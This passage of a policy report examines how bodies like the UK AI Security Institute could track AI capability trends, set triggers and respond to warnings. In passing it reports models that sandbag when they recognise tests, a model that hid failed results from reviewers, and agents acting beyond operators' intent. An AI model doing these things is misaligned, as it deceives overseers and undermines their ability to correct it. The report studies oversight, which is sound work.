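These figures describe the time horizon, not harm. Most other scores can't support such a calculation. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post about the vertical axes of AI charts, argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better.

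The budget also works backwards. If officials want capability to grow by no more than a factor k before they act, the whole chain has to take less than

L = T × log2(k)

If the doubling time T is 4 months, a response within one doubling must come within 4 months. Reporting every three months instead of every six would shorten the average delay by a month and a half and cut the growth in the table from 8-fold to about 6-fold.

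Faster measurements provide weaker evidence. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so those tests no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. The company therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A slow trial can still justify alarm about a newer model, which is presumably at least as capable as the one tested, but it can't justify reassurance. A monitoring body could therefore act provisionally on quick tests and use slow ones to decide whether to go further.

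### Trends, ranges and several series

A single score with no trend is of little use to a government that will act a year later. A monitoring body should publish the latest value, the doubling time and a range for each. It should also use several measures, because any single measure can mislead.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares two measures of AI progress. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two, with a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024. METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024. A 40 per cent acceleration would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months, and a 90 per cent acceleration would shorten it to 3.7 months. Growth over a year would then be about 5 times or nearly 10 times, respectively. Both series show that progress sped up, but a planner should see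 both figures rather than their average.

The choice of which models to include can also create or hide an acceleration. In its wider study, Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. For example, one version included only models that beat every earlier release, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Preparing these versions takes an analyst little time, and a trend that appears in all four is much more believable.

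Any single test will eventually stop measuring progress. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting their results. Someone tracking only MMLU would have seen progress slow down just as it sped up on other measures.

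Several series can also reduce false alarms. Suppose that each of three tests has a 10 per cent chance of a false signal and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real danger. If the body acts when at least two of the three agree, and their errors are independent, the chances become

false alarm: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 3 per cent

detection: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 90 per cent

Both are better than with one test. But the errors of AI tests are only partly independent. If a model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, all three could fail together.

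At least one series should therefore not depend on how a model behaves. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. A model can't distort those figures by underperforming, although a company could argue about which research belongs in which category. Lorica suggests tracking how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Both are harder to measure but closer to what people fear.

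### Forecasts that somebody scores

An agency that publishes only measurements can be wrong about the trend for a long time without anyone noticing. If it also forecasts its next measurement, with a probability or a range, its errors become visible. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 therefore scored about 0.95 on that question, and the experts who said 8.6 per cent scored 0.84. One question proves little, but a public average over dozens would show readers how far to trust the next forecast.

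Scores can also reveal a wrong doubling time, though not immediately. If a body believes that the time horizon doubles every 7 months when it really doubles every 3.6, its forecast will be 24 per cent too low after three months and 43 per cent too low after six. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could detect the first miss from one such estimate. Several misses in the same direction, across several series, would be much stronger evidence that the doubling time was wrong. The IEA's solar projections missed in the same direction for years, and publishing a score beside each new edition would have alerted readers.

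A new monitoring body has no track record, but it can test its methods on old data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods this way. Some predicted a test score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a test score. Such checks take little effort, but success on old data is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because researchers choose their methods already knowing roughly what happened.

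When a public agency's forecasts are scored, newspapers will quote its worst misses, whereas McAndrew and Reich's modellers got weekly feedback in private. The agency's staff may respond by choosing only easy questions or giving very wide ranges. Someone outside the agency should therefore choose some of the questions, and the score should penalise ranges that are wider than necessary.

### Austin's hospital trigger

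A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated action. One of the best-documented examples comes from Austin, Texas, which ordered people to stay at home on 24 March 2020. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, which the city drew on for its decision, projected that a two-week delay would bring the peak in hospital demand forward by four weeks and leave too few intensive care beds. On 1 May Texas forced the city to relax its rules, and local leaders wanted to know when they would have to tighten them again.

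In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) proposed a rule based on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions across the city's hospitals. The city would lock down if the average rose above 80 a day before the end of September 2020, or above 215 a day after that. It would reopen when the average fell back below the threshold and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60 per cent of the beds available for them. The researchers preferred admissions to confirmed cases, which depended on how much testing there was, and to deaths, which came later. Averaging over a week kept one bad day from triggering a lockdown.

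To calculate the thresholds, they fitted an epidemic model to Austin's hospital data from 13 March to 16 April. The model divided people into ten groups by age and risk. They then had it switch between a lockdown that cut transmission by 90 per cent and a relaxed state that cut it by 40 per cent, and searched for the thresholds that gave the fewest expected days of lockdown across 300 simulated epidemics while keeping the chance of overfilling the hospitals at or below 1 per cent.

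The result was an expected 135 days of lockdown by September 2021, compared with 555 if the city never reopened. A cautious round number, such as 50 admissions a day, would also have protected the hospitals, but with more than 150 extra days of lockdown.

The calculation depended heavily on the assumption that people at high risk would cut their exposure by 95 per cent. If they cut it by only 80 per cent, the best thresholds fell to 30 and 110 admissions, and the expected lockdown grew to almost a year. The rule was also designed to protect hospitals, not to minimise deaths. The model projected about 2,900 deaths with the trigger and 81 with a permanent lockdown.

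Austin adopted a version with several stages in May 2020. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how it performed. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, and the modellers concluded that the strictest stages had to start earlier. The city entered the red stage, its strictest, on 23 December. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked 20 days later, just below 200. With the old thresholds, the city would probably have run out of beds.

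By March 2021 Austin's county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. This is weak evidence that the trigger worked, because Austin differs from the rest of the state in many other ways, and the city's mayor and some of the system's designers co-wrote the paper. The bed count is better evidence, since the rule was meant to keep intensive care within capacity.

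Yang and colleagues also simulated other rules on the same epidemic, from October 2020 to September 2021, with 331 beds.

| Rule | Chance of running out of intensive care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's admissions rule, four stages | 2.7% | 14 |
| Admissions rule with only two stages | 1.7% | 65 |
| France's rule, based on intensive care occupancy | 38% | 39 |
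| Harvard's rule, based on confirmed cases | 0% | 42 |

The French rule did worse than Austin's in both columns. Patients reach intensive care later than they reach hospital, so a rule triggered by full intensive care beds starts restrictions too late, and they then have to last longer. The two-stage rule kept only the strictest stage and one with modest limits. It led to much longer lockdowns, probably because the city had no step in between, such as closing indoor dining, to slow the virus further before a full lockdown.

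Duque and colleagues wanted such triggers to "guide rather than dictate policy". If one nursing home caused a jump in admissions, for example, the city could wait to act. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* reports that their colleagues also published forecasts three weeks ahead and later checked them against what happened. The city was less open about changing its thresholds. To avoid undermining public trust, it delayed announcing the change until admissions began to rise, although people would have had more reason to trust a change made before it could affect any decision.

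### If-then commitments and legal thresholds

The AI equivalent of Austin's rule is an if-then commitment, which requires a company to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for dangers that don't exist yet without slowing AI development unnecessarily. Karnofsky (2024), who had helped develop such policies, adds that the company would delay the model's release if necessary.

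Companies usually define X as a kind of help that a model could give. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. To test for this, researchers can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. The difference measures the danger much more directly than an exam score does, but the test takes longer, and a company still has to decide how large a difference is too large.

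Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic's best example of a trigger that worked came in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It acted without proof of danger, as a company with a low action threshold should, because it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest models posed little risk of helping people make such weapons.

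Laws mostly use simpler triggers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. A developer can predict the number of operations before training begins, so the trigger has almost no detection lag. Nobody has to agree on what the model can do, either.

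A computing threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a model just below the legal limit would be as capable as one that needed eight times the limit when the law was written. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration. A computing threshold is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine, but it needs regular revision and can't show which of them are dangerous.

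### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Until 2026 Anthropic's policy went further than requiring filters. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without protections that kept the risk acceptable, which in effect meant pausing if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

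Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. The company also found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models came close to the thresholds, but no test could establish whether they had crossed them, so Anthropic could not persuade other companies or governments that it was time to act. It complained that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the protections needed at higher levels, such as security against the best-equipped foreign intelligence agencies.

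A more worrying reason, described by Karnofsky (2026) in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is the pressure he felt to conclude that models had not crossed one of the higher thresholds. He had joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy. Declaring a threshold crossed would have required the company to stop or slow down, at enormous cost. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. But if a trigger would hurt the people who take the measurement, they have a reason to underestimate, and the measurement becomes less reliable when it matters most.

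Karnofsky originally hoped that a company would cross a recognisable line early enough to avoid serious risk and late enough to persuade the world to act. He now thinks no such line exists. Nine months after Anthropic tightened its protections against biological and chemical weapons, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He fears that a pause based on such inconclusive evidence would look like a false alarm.

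*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ambiguity. It imagines the triggers people might have written in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as an AI system that appears to deceive its makers. Models have since done most of these things or come close, and nobody paused, so the post argues that companies should pause now. Its author chose the triggers after the events, which weakens the argument. But it is a fair warning that people get used to each new capability and stop treating it as a trigger, which is the best reason to write triggers down early.

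Williams and Freund, at the research organisation GovAI, first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They also point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without them. On balance, they would rather the company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would probably break. Their preference is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't rely on a voluntary trigger if the action it requires would put a company far behind its competitors.

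Revising a trigger isn't always a bad sign. Austin's modellers changed their thresholds because the number of beds had changed, and they kept the same goal. Anthropic, however, changed what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. It also revises its policy often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more from February to July 2026. Publishing a list of changes is good practice, but a trigger is closer to a statement of intent than a commitment if its owner can rewrite it every few weeks.

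Austin's trigger had several advantages that Anthropic's lacked. Hospitals counted the admissions and had no reason to undercount them. The rule covered everyone in the city, so nobody who obeyed it lost business to a rival who didn't. The milder stages came first, and people already knew what a lockdown involved. Anthropic carried out the more manageable step, the filters of May 2025, but gave up the one that was too demanding. AI triggers are therefore more likely to remain in force if they start with manageable steps, someone other than the developer takes the measurement, and they bind all the leading companies at once.

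### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that would serve as a trigger binding several companies. He wanted to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's figures, although they would help competitors, and Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's.

Perplexity has advantages for a monitoring body. It is a single number from a simple test, and companies can calculate it before the later stages of training. Kaplan accepts that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It could therefore cut months from the lag budget.

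It is much less suitable as a limit. Pachocki himself named four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list and discuss. Companies' figures are hard to compare, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve the first problem with a shared set of test texts. They are more worried about cheating, which is easy to see from the formula. If a model gives probability p1 to the first word of a text, p2 to the second and so on up to pn, its perplexity is

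e^(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn)/n)

If any of these probabilities is zero, the perplexity is infinite. A company could make an extremely capable model look hopeless on this measure by training it never to write the letter Z. Auditors would catch that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one, so they would have to read the training code and data.

A limit would also change what companies work on. Lorica describes Anthropic's concern that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which is harder to align, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call these saved-up improvements an overhang, because a company that had them could jump ahead as soon as the limit was relaxed.

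Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best ones (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same ratio applied to leading models and to the time horizon, a strict limit would lengthen a 3.6-month doubling time to about 7 months, roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025. Ivanov warns that the ratio may not apply, particularly if companies put all their effort into other kinds of progress.

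Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for. Monitoring bodies could ask for perplexity figures now, without waiting for the companies to settle this, and use them as one series among several. A company has much less reason to distort a number while no penalty depends on it.

### Working back from the danger

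The lag budget also shows where to set a trigger. If serious danger begins at a level H, and an action takes L months to have its effect, the trigger has to be at or below

H / 2^(L/T)

Suppose officials think AI systems would become seriously dangerous if they could reliably carry out attacks on computer networks that take a skilled person 160 hours.

| Action | Time needed | Trigger, T = 4 months | Trigger, T = 7 months |
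|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law on such models | 12 months | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| Replace old software in hospitals | 8 months | 40 hours | 72 hours |
| Train emergency response teams | 4 months | 80 hours | 108 hours |

The slowest actions need the lowest triggers, so officials have to start them when the evidence is weakest. This is easier to accept if the first step is only preparation. A government can draft a law at 20 hours and decide later whether to pass it, just as the US government could have made swine flu vaccine in 1976 without injecting anyone. Officials will also start too late if they overestimate the doubling time. If they assume 7 months and it is actually 4, they start drafting the law at 49 hours, and by the time it takes effect AI systems can carry out 390-hour attacks.

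H, the dangerous level, is the hardest figure to find. Austin could calculate its trigger because it knew how many intensive care beds it had, but nobody has a comparable number for AI. If H could be anywhere from 40 to 640 hours, the trigger for an action that takes 12 months could be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. Officials should use the low end of that range for preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as drafting a law or testing hospital software, and ask for stronger evidence before they restrict what companies can build.

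## What powers and public voice an AI monitor needs

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that people might lose the ability to control AI. Burnham read parts of the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to a committee of MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. In 2020, by contrast, about seven weeks passed between the scientists' warning to Boris Johnson and the first Covid lockdown.

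### The AISI letter and the government's response

Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the session in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the passages Burnham read out, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Nobody knows how far the process will go, or whether AI could one day build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it.

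Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes another part of the letter, in which the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. Faisal also gives some of the evidence. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 per cent of runs it suspected it was being tested.

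Burnham responded with four principles. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the wrong hands. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and said Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

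None of these steps restricts what AI companies can do today. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain will host the leaders' summit in November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

The letter was probably only part of the reason Burnham acted so quickly. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and he told the MPs that he had taken considerable advice before making his statement.

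### How the letter compares with earlier warnings

The letter gave Burnham a trend, which is more than ministers got from the 80 per cent scenario in February 2020. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Over a year, the two figures give

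T = 8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

T = 5 months: 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

However, "even faster" gave no figure, and the latest figure was nine months old. With a five-month doubling time, tasks become about 3.5 times as long in nine months. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had already told Parliament about a five-month doubling time twelve weeks earlier, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), and had added that the most recent models were well above the trend.

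The directors stated their confidence only in words. A minister who takes "highly uncertain" to mean a 5 per cent chance and one who takes it to mean 50 per cent could make opposite decisions after reading the same letter. Experiments also suggest that a numerical range reduces trust less than a vague caveat does. AISI would have had a fair reason to avoid a percentage, since there are no past cases to calculate one from and a single figure can dominate news coverage. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how Burnham faced questions in the House of Commons in September after a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Even so, a wide range, such as 20 to 60 per cent by the end of 2027, would have given him more information than the word "could".

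The passages Burnham read out contain no recommendation and no date for AISI to review the question. AISI leaves policy to ministers, but it could set out options without choosing between them, as SAGE's modellers should have done earlier with lockdowns. The Prime Minister's Office gave dates for the new standards and a cyber defence plan, but not for a new risk assessment. If the trend is speeding up, a warning with no review date becomes outdated without anyone noticing.

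Publishing the letter immediately let people check claims about it. Burnham told the MPs that self-improving AI seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The phrase was his own, but the Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, attributed it to AISI's letter. Anyone can now compare the letter with Burnham's statement and see that the directors were more cautious than the prime minister. In March 2020 nobody outside government could make such a comparison, because SAGE published its minutes only later.

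### Access to models

A monitor can't measure a model that its developer won't share. AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the aim of ensuring that progress in AI didn't catch Britain "off guard", but Parliament has never given it any legal right of access. The table compares AISI with three other bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission.

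| Body | Access to models | Place in government | Who has to act on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary | Inside a UK department | Nobody |
| CAISI, as of 2025 | Voluntary | Inside a US department | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | Legal right | Inside the European Commission | Companies, if the Commission orders it |
| METR | Negotiated with each company | None | Nobody |

Voluntary access has worked well at times. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and AISI published its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is a short lag when abilities double over months. Anthropic and OpenAI also worked voluntarily with both AISI and CAISI in 2025 to strengthen their models' safeguards, according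 to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

It has also failed. In 2024 MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and they asked the next government to name any that had refused, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI got its access back after 17 days.

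The 17-day break did little harm, because at a five-month doubling time, the tasks models can manage lengthen by only about 8 per cent in 17 days. The episode is still worrying because a foreign government could cut off Britain's main source of information with a request. If the break had lasted a year, AISI would have been judging current models by predecessors that could manage tasks only a fifth as long.

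The EU's AI Act instead gives the Commission legal power to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for these enforcement powers, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them. A monitor also needs staff who can interpret the information it obtains, and AISI has been good at recruiting technical experts even though it pays less than companies do.

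A committee of British MPs wants similar powers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to see models or any power to stop a company from releasing one. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

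The main risk of a legal right is that Britain could lose the access it already has. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and British law hardly reaches them. A company could respond to a new law by releasing its models late in Britain or not at all, and the US government might support the company. Britain could reduce this risk by tying the duty to sales in Britain and accepting another trusted government's test results where they exist. But AISI would then depend on that government's tests, which might miss a problem that its own would have caught.

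AISI and CAISI currently use different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to this, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Common reporting rules would save companies work and make results easier to compare. It would still help if each body kept some tests of its own, because different tests are less likely to fail in the same way.

### Independence from ministers and companies

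All three public bodies in the table are part of a government, so their staff have a direct route to decision-makers. Some have had two jobs. Computer Weekly notes that Jade Leung, a senior figure at AISI, was also AI adviser to the then prime minister. An adviser in that position can explain a doubling time to the prime minister in person, which would have been valuable in March 2020, but may find it harder to publish something that embarrasses him. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer seemed to wear "two hats" in a similar way.

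Burnham's office said he had asked AISI to publish its letter. This was the right decision, but it doesn't show that AISI could have published it if he had objected. AISI also says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals. AISI's doubling times and confidence levels are much less sensitive. Parliament could require AISI to publish those on fixed dates, so that their release no longer depends on a minister's permission.

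METR doesn't answer to any minister, but it needs companies to give it access. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes it as an independent organisation with close ties to the industry it monitors, and points out that Anthropic both commissioned the recent assessment and redacted evidence from it. Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham, who said he had been talking to the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. He didn't say whether Anthropic would release the evidence.

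Companies can also influence public monitors without breaking any rule. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gradually gains control over its overseers, and asked for stronger safeguards at the institute. A more recent letter on the UK Parliament website expresses concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, has been appointed to a global lobbying role.

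Money is another route. In October the government promised AISI another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for the same laboratory. The full amount would be twice what the government set aside for the laboratory.

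There is little sign that dependence has made AISI timid. Its directors told the prime minister that nobody knows how to make models reliably do what developers intend, and AISI published unflattering results about OpenAI's newest model. But outsiders can't see any findings AISI chooses not to publish, so they can't rule out that dependence influences those choices.

To make AISI less reliant on early access, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help British testing companies grow and that it research ways to verify developers' claims about their models. Verification would be useful even if AISI lost access again. Promoting an industry is riskier, because AISI might become reluctant to criticise companies it was supposed to promote. Burnham's idea of placing independent experts inside AI companies has a similar trade-off. The experts could see models months before release, which would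 remove one of the longest delays in the lag budget, but working beside a company's staff every day may lead them to share the staff's view of the risks.

### Compulsory incident reporting

AI harm has no measure equivalent to hospital admissions. Incident reports could partly fill that gap, and they would also address the problem WHO had with Guinea's incomplete Ebola figures. According to Narayan, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself all reported incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. These are only the incidents that somebody chose to disclose, so their number is a poor guide to how many occurred.

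Britain is moving towards compulsory incident reporting, but mainly by the victims of cyberattacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It might not cover an AI agent that escapes from a test inside an AI company. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that ministers are also considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

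Near misses are worth including because small counts can't reveal a trend. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two counts, a and b, by about √(a + b):

4 incidents, then 8: a rise of 4, compared with √12 ≈ 3.5

200 near misses, then 400: a rise of 200, compared with √600 ≈ 24

Both counts doubled, but only the first rise could easily be due to chance. An AI monitoring body that waited for a clear trend in serious incidents might have to wait through several more doublings.

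Reports can mislead too. Burnham told the MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If reports had doubled every month, those six months would add up to

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 63/64

of November's total, so his figure is what monthly doubling would produce. It would also fit a low, steady number followed by one sudden jump. Some of the increase may even come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, especially after the well-publicised attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that month. The government could settle much of this by publishing the monthly totals.

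The main drawback of a legal duty to report is that companies will interpret it to suit themselves. If a report can lead to a lawsuit, they will report as little as possible. If they face heavy fines for omissions, they may send thousands of trivial reports that bury the important ones. A sensible rule would shield companies from penalties when they promptly report a near miss and penalise them when they hide one.

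### Graded alerts

A graded alert would give AISI a way to express concern that falls between silence and a letter to the prime minister. WHO had no formal middle alert level in 2014 and still has none. *Guardrails for growth* puts the lack of agreed definitions of harm and acceptable risk first on its list of gaps. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a step towards such definitions by starting to separate routine uses of AI in research from the arrangements that need stronger safeguards.

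The levels below are illustrative. They use the share of a company's research and development that AI leads.

| Level | Condition at any leading company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI leads 5 per cent of research | The company reports the share every month |
| 2 | AI leads 25 per cent | Outside experts check how it monitors its models |
| 3 | AI leads 50 per cent, and the experts can't confirm that the monitoring works | Ministers decide within a month whether to restrict training |

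By its own figures, Anthropic went from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, so it would have passed the first two levels within six months. That is at least 4.7 doublings, or one every five and a half weeks. This growth must slow as the share approaches 100 per cent, but the company could still reach level 3 before its next six-monthly Risk Report. Levels are useful only if someone measures often enough to notice when a company passes one. The measurement is also open to argument, because Anthropic decides what counts as AI "leading" a piece of research.

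The biggest danger of graded alerts is political pressure. A minister who has promised economic growth from AI would rather see level 1 than level 2. Britain has dealt with this problem in counter-terrorism, where the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the national threat level independently of ministers. AISI could set the AI alert level in the same way, and ministers would still decide how to respond. People may also get used to a level that stays high for years, so each level should require specific actions.

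### A duty to reply

AISI's findings don't bind anyone, so a less interested prime minister could have ignored the November letter. Britain similarly failed to act on the lessons of its 2016 exercise on MERS.

Parliament already has a rule that would help. When a select committee makes recommendations, the government has two months to respond, as it did after the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). A similar rule could apply to formal warnings from AISI. Whether two months is fast enough depends on the doubling time:

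T = 5 months: 2^(2/5) ≈ 1.3

T = 3 days: 2^(60/3) ≈ 1 million

The deadline is reasonable for AI at its present speed, though it would be too long to be useful in an epidemic. If AI's doubling time shortened, the deadline would have to shorten too.

The duty to answer also needs to fall on a named body. The Joint Committee found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain, so each department can easily assume that another will answer. Burnham's new cabinet committee is the obvious choice, because its chair can give orders to every department.

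A duty to reply can produce empty replies, such as the government's statement that it "broadly agrees" with the Covid-19 Inquiry. In a useful reply, the government would say what it will do and by when, or explain why it will do nothing and what evidence would change its mind. Ministers who have to answer every formal warning may also privately ask AISI to send fewer. Publishing AISI's measurements on fixed dates would make that harder to hide.

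The monitor should also have to answer questions from legislators, who can hardly defend its independence if they can't question its staff. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, MPs complained that AISI had left their meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when Parliament wasn't sitting.

### Preparing early and restricting later

Most of Burnham's measures would be useful even if AI progress slowed, so they avoid the mistake of 1976, when the US government made a single decision both to produce a vaccine and to inject everyone. The measures include a review of every department's cyber defences, and the autumn budget put another £500 million into testing AI and protecting public services. Cabinet Office officials are also working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies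 governments usually plan for.

The action threshold, C/H, shows how different the standards of evidence should be. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure would prevent £50 billion of harm:

£500 million of preparation: 0.5/50 = 1 per cent

£10 billion in losses from halting new models: 10/50 = 20 per cent

A government could reasonably do the first based on AISI's letter alone, but to do the second it would need the probability, which isn't in the passages Burnham read out.

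Some restrictions need to be prepared early. Britain has no power to stop the release of a dangerous model, and passing a law could take a year or more. Parliament could create the power now and require a further vote, or a given alert level, before ministers could use it. The law itself would cost little, but companies might invest less in a country where ministers could halt their products, and a government might be tempted to use the power for other purposes.

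A policy of preparing first can also become an excuse for delay. Announcing reviews, committees and summits is easier than confronting a large company, and a government can keep doing it for years. With each preparatory step, the government should therefore state the condition under which it would go further, which Burnham's announcement did not do.

### A public record of changed advice

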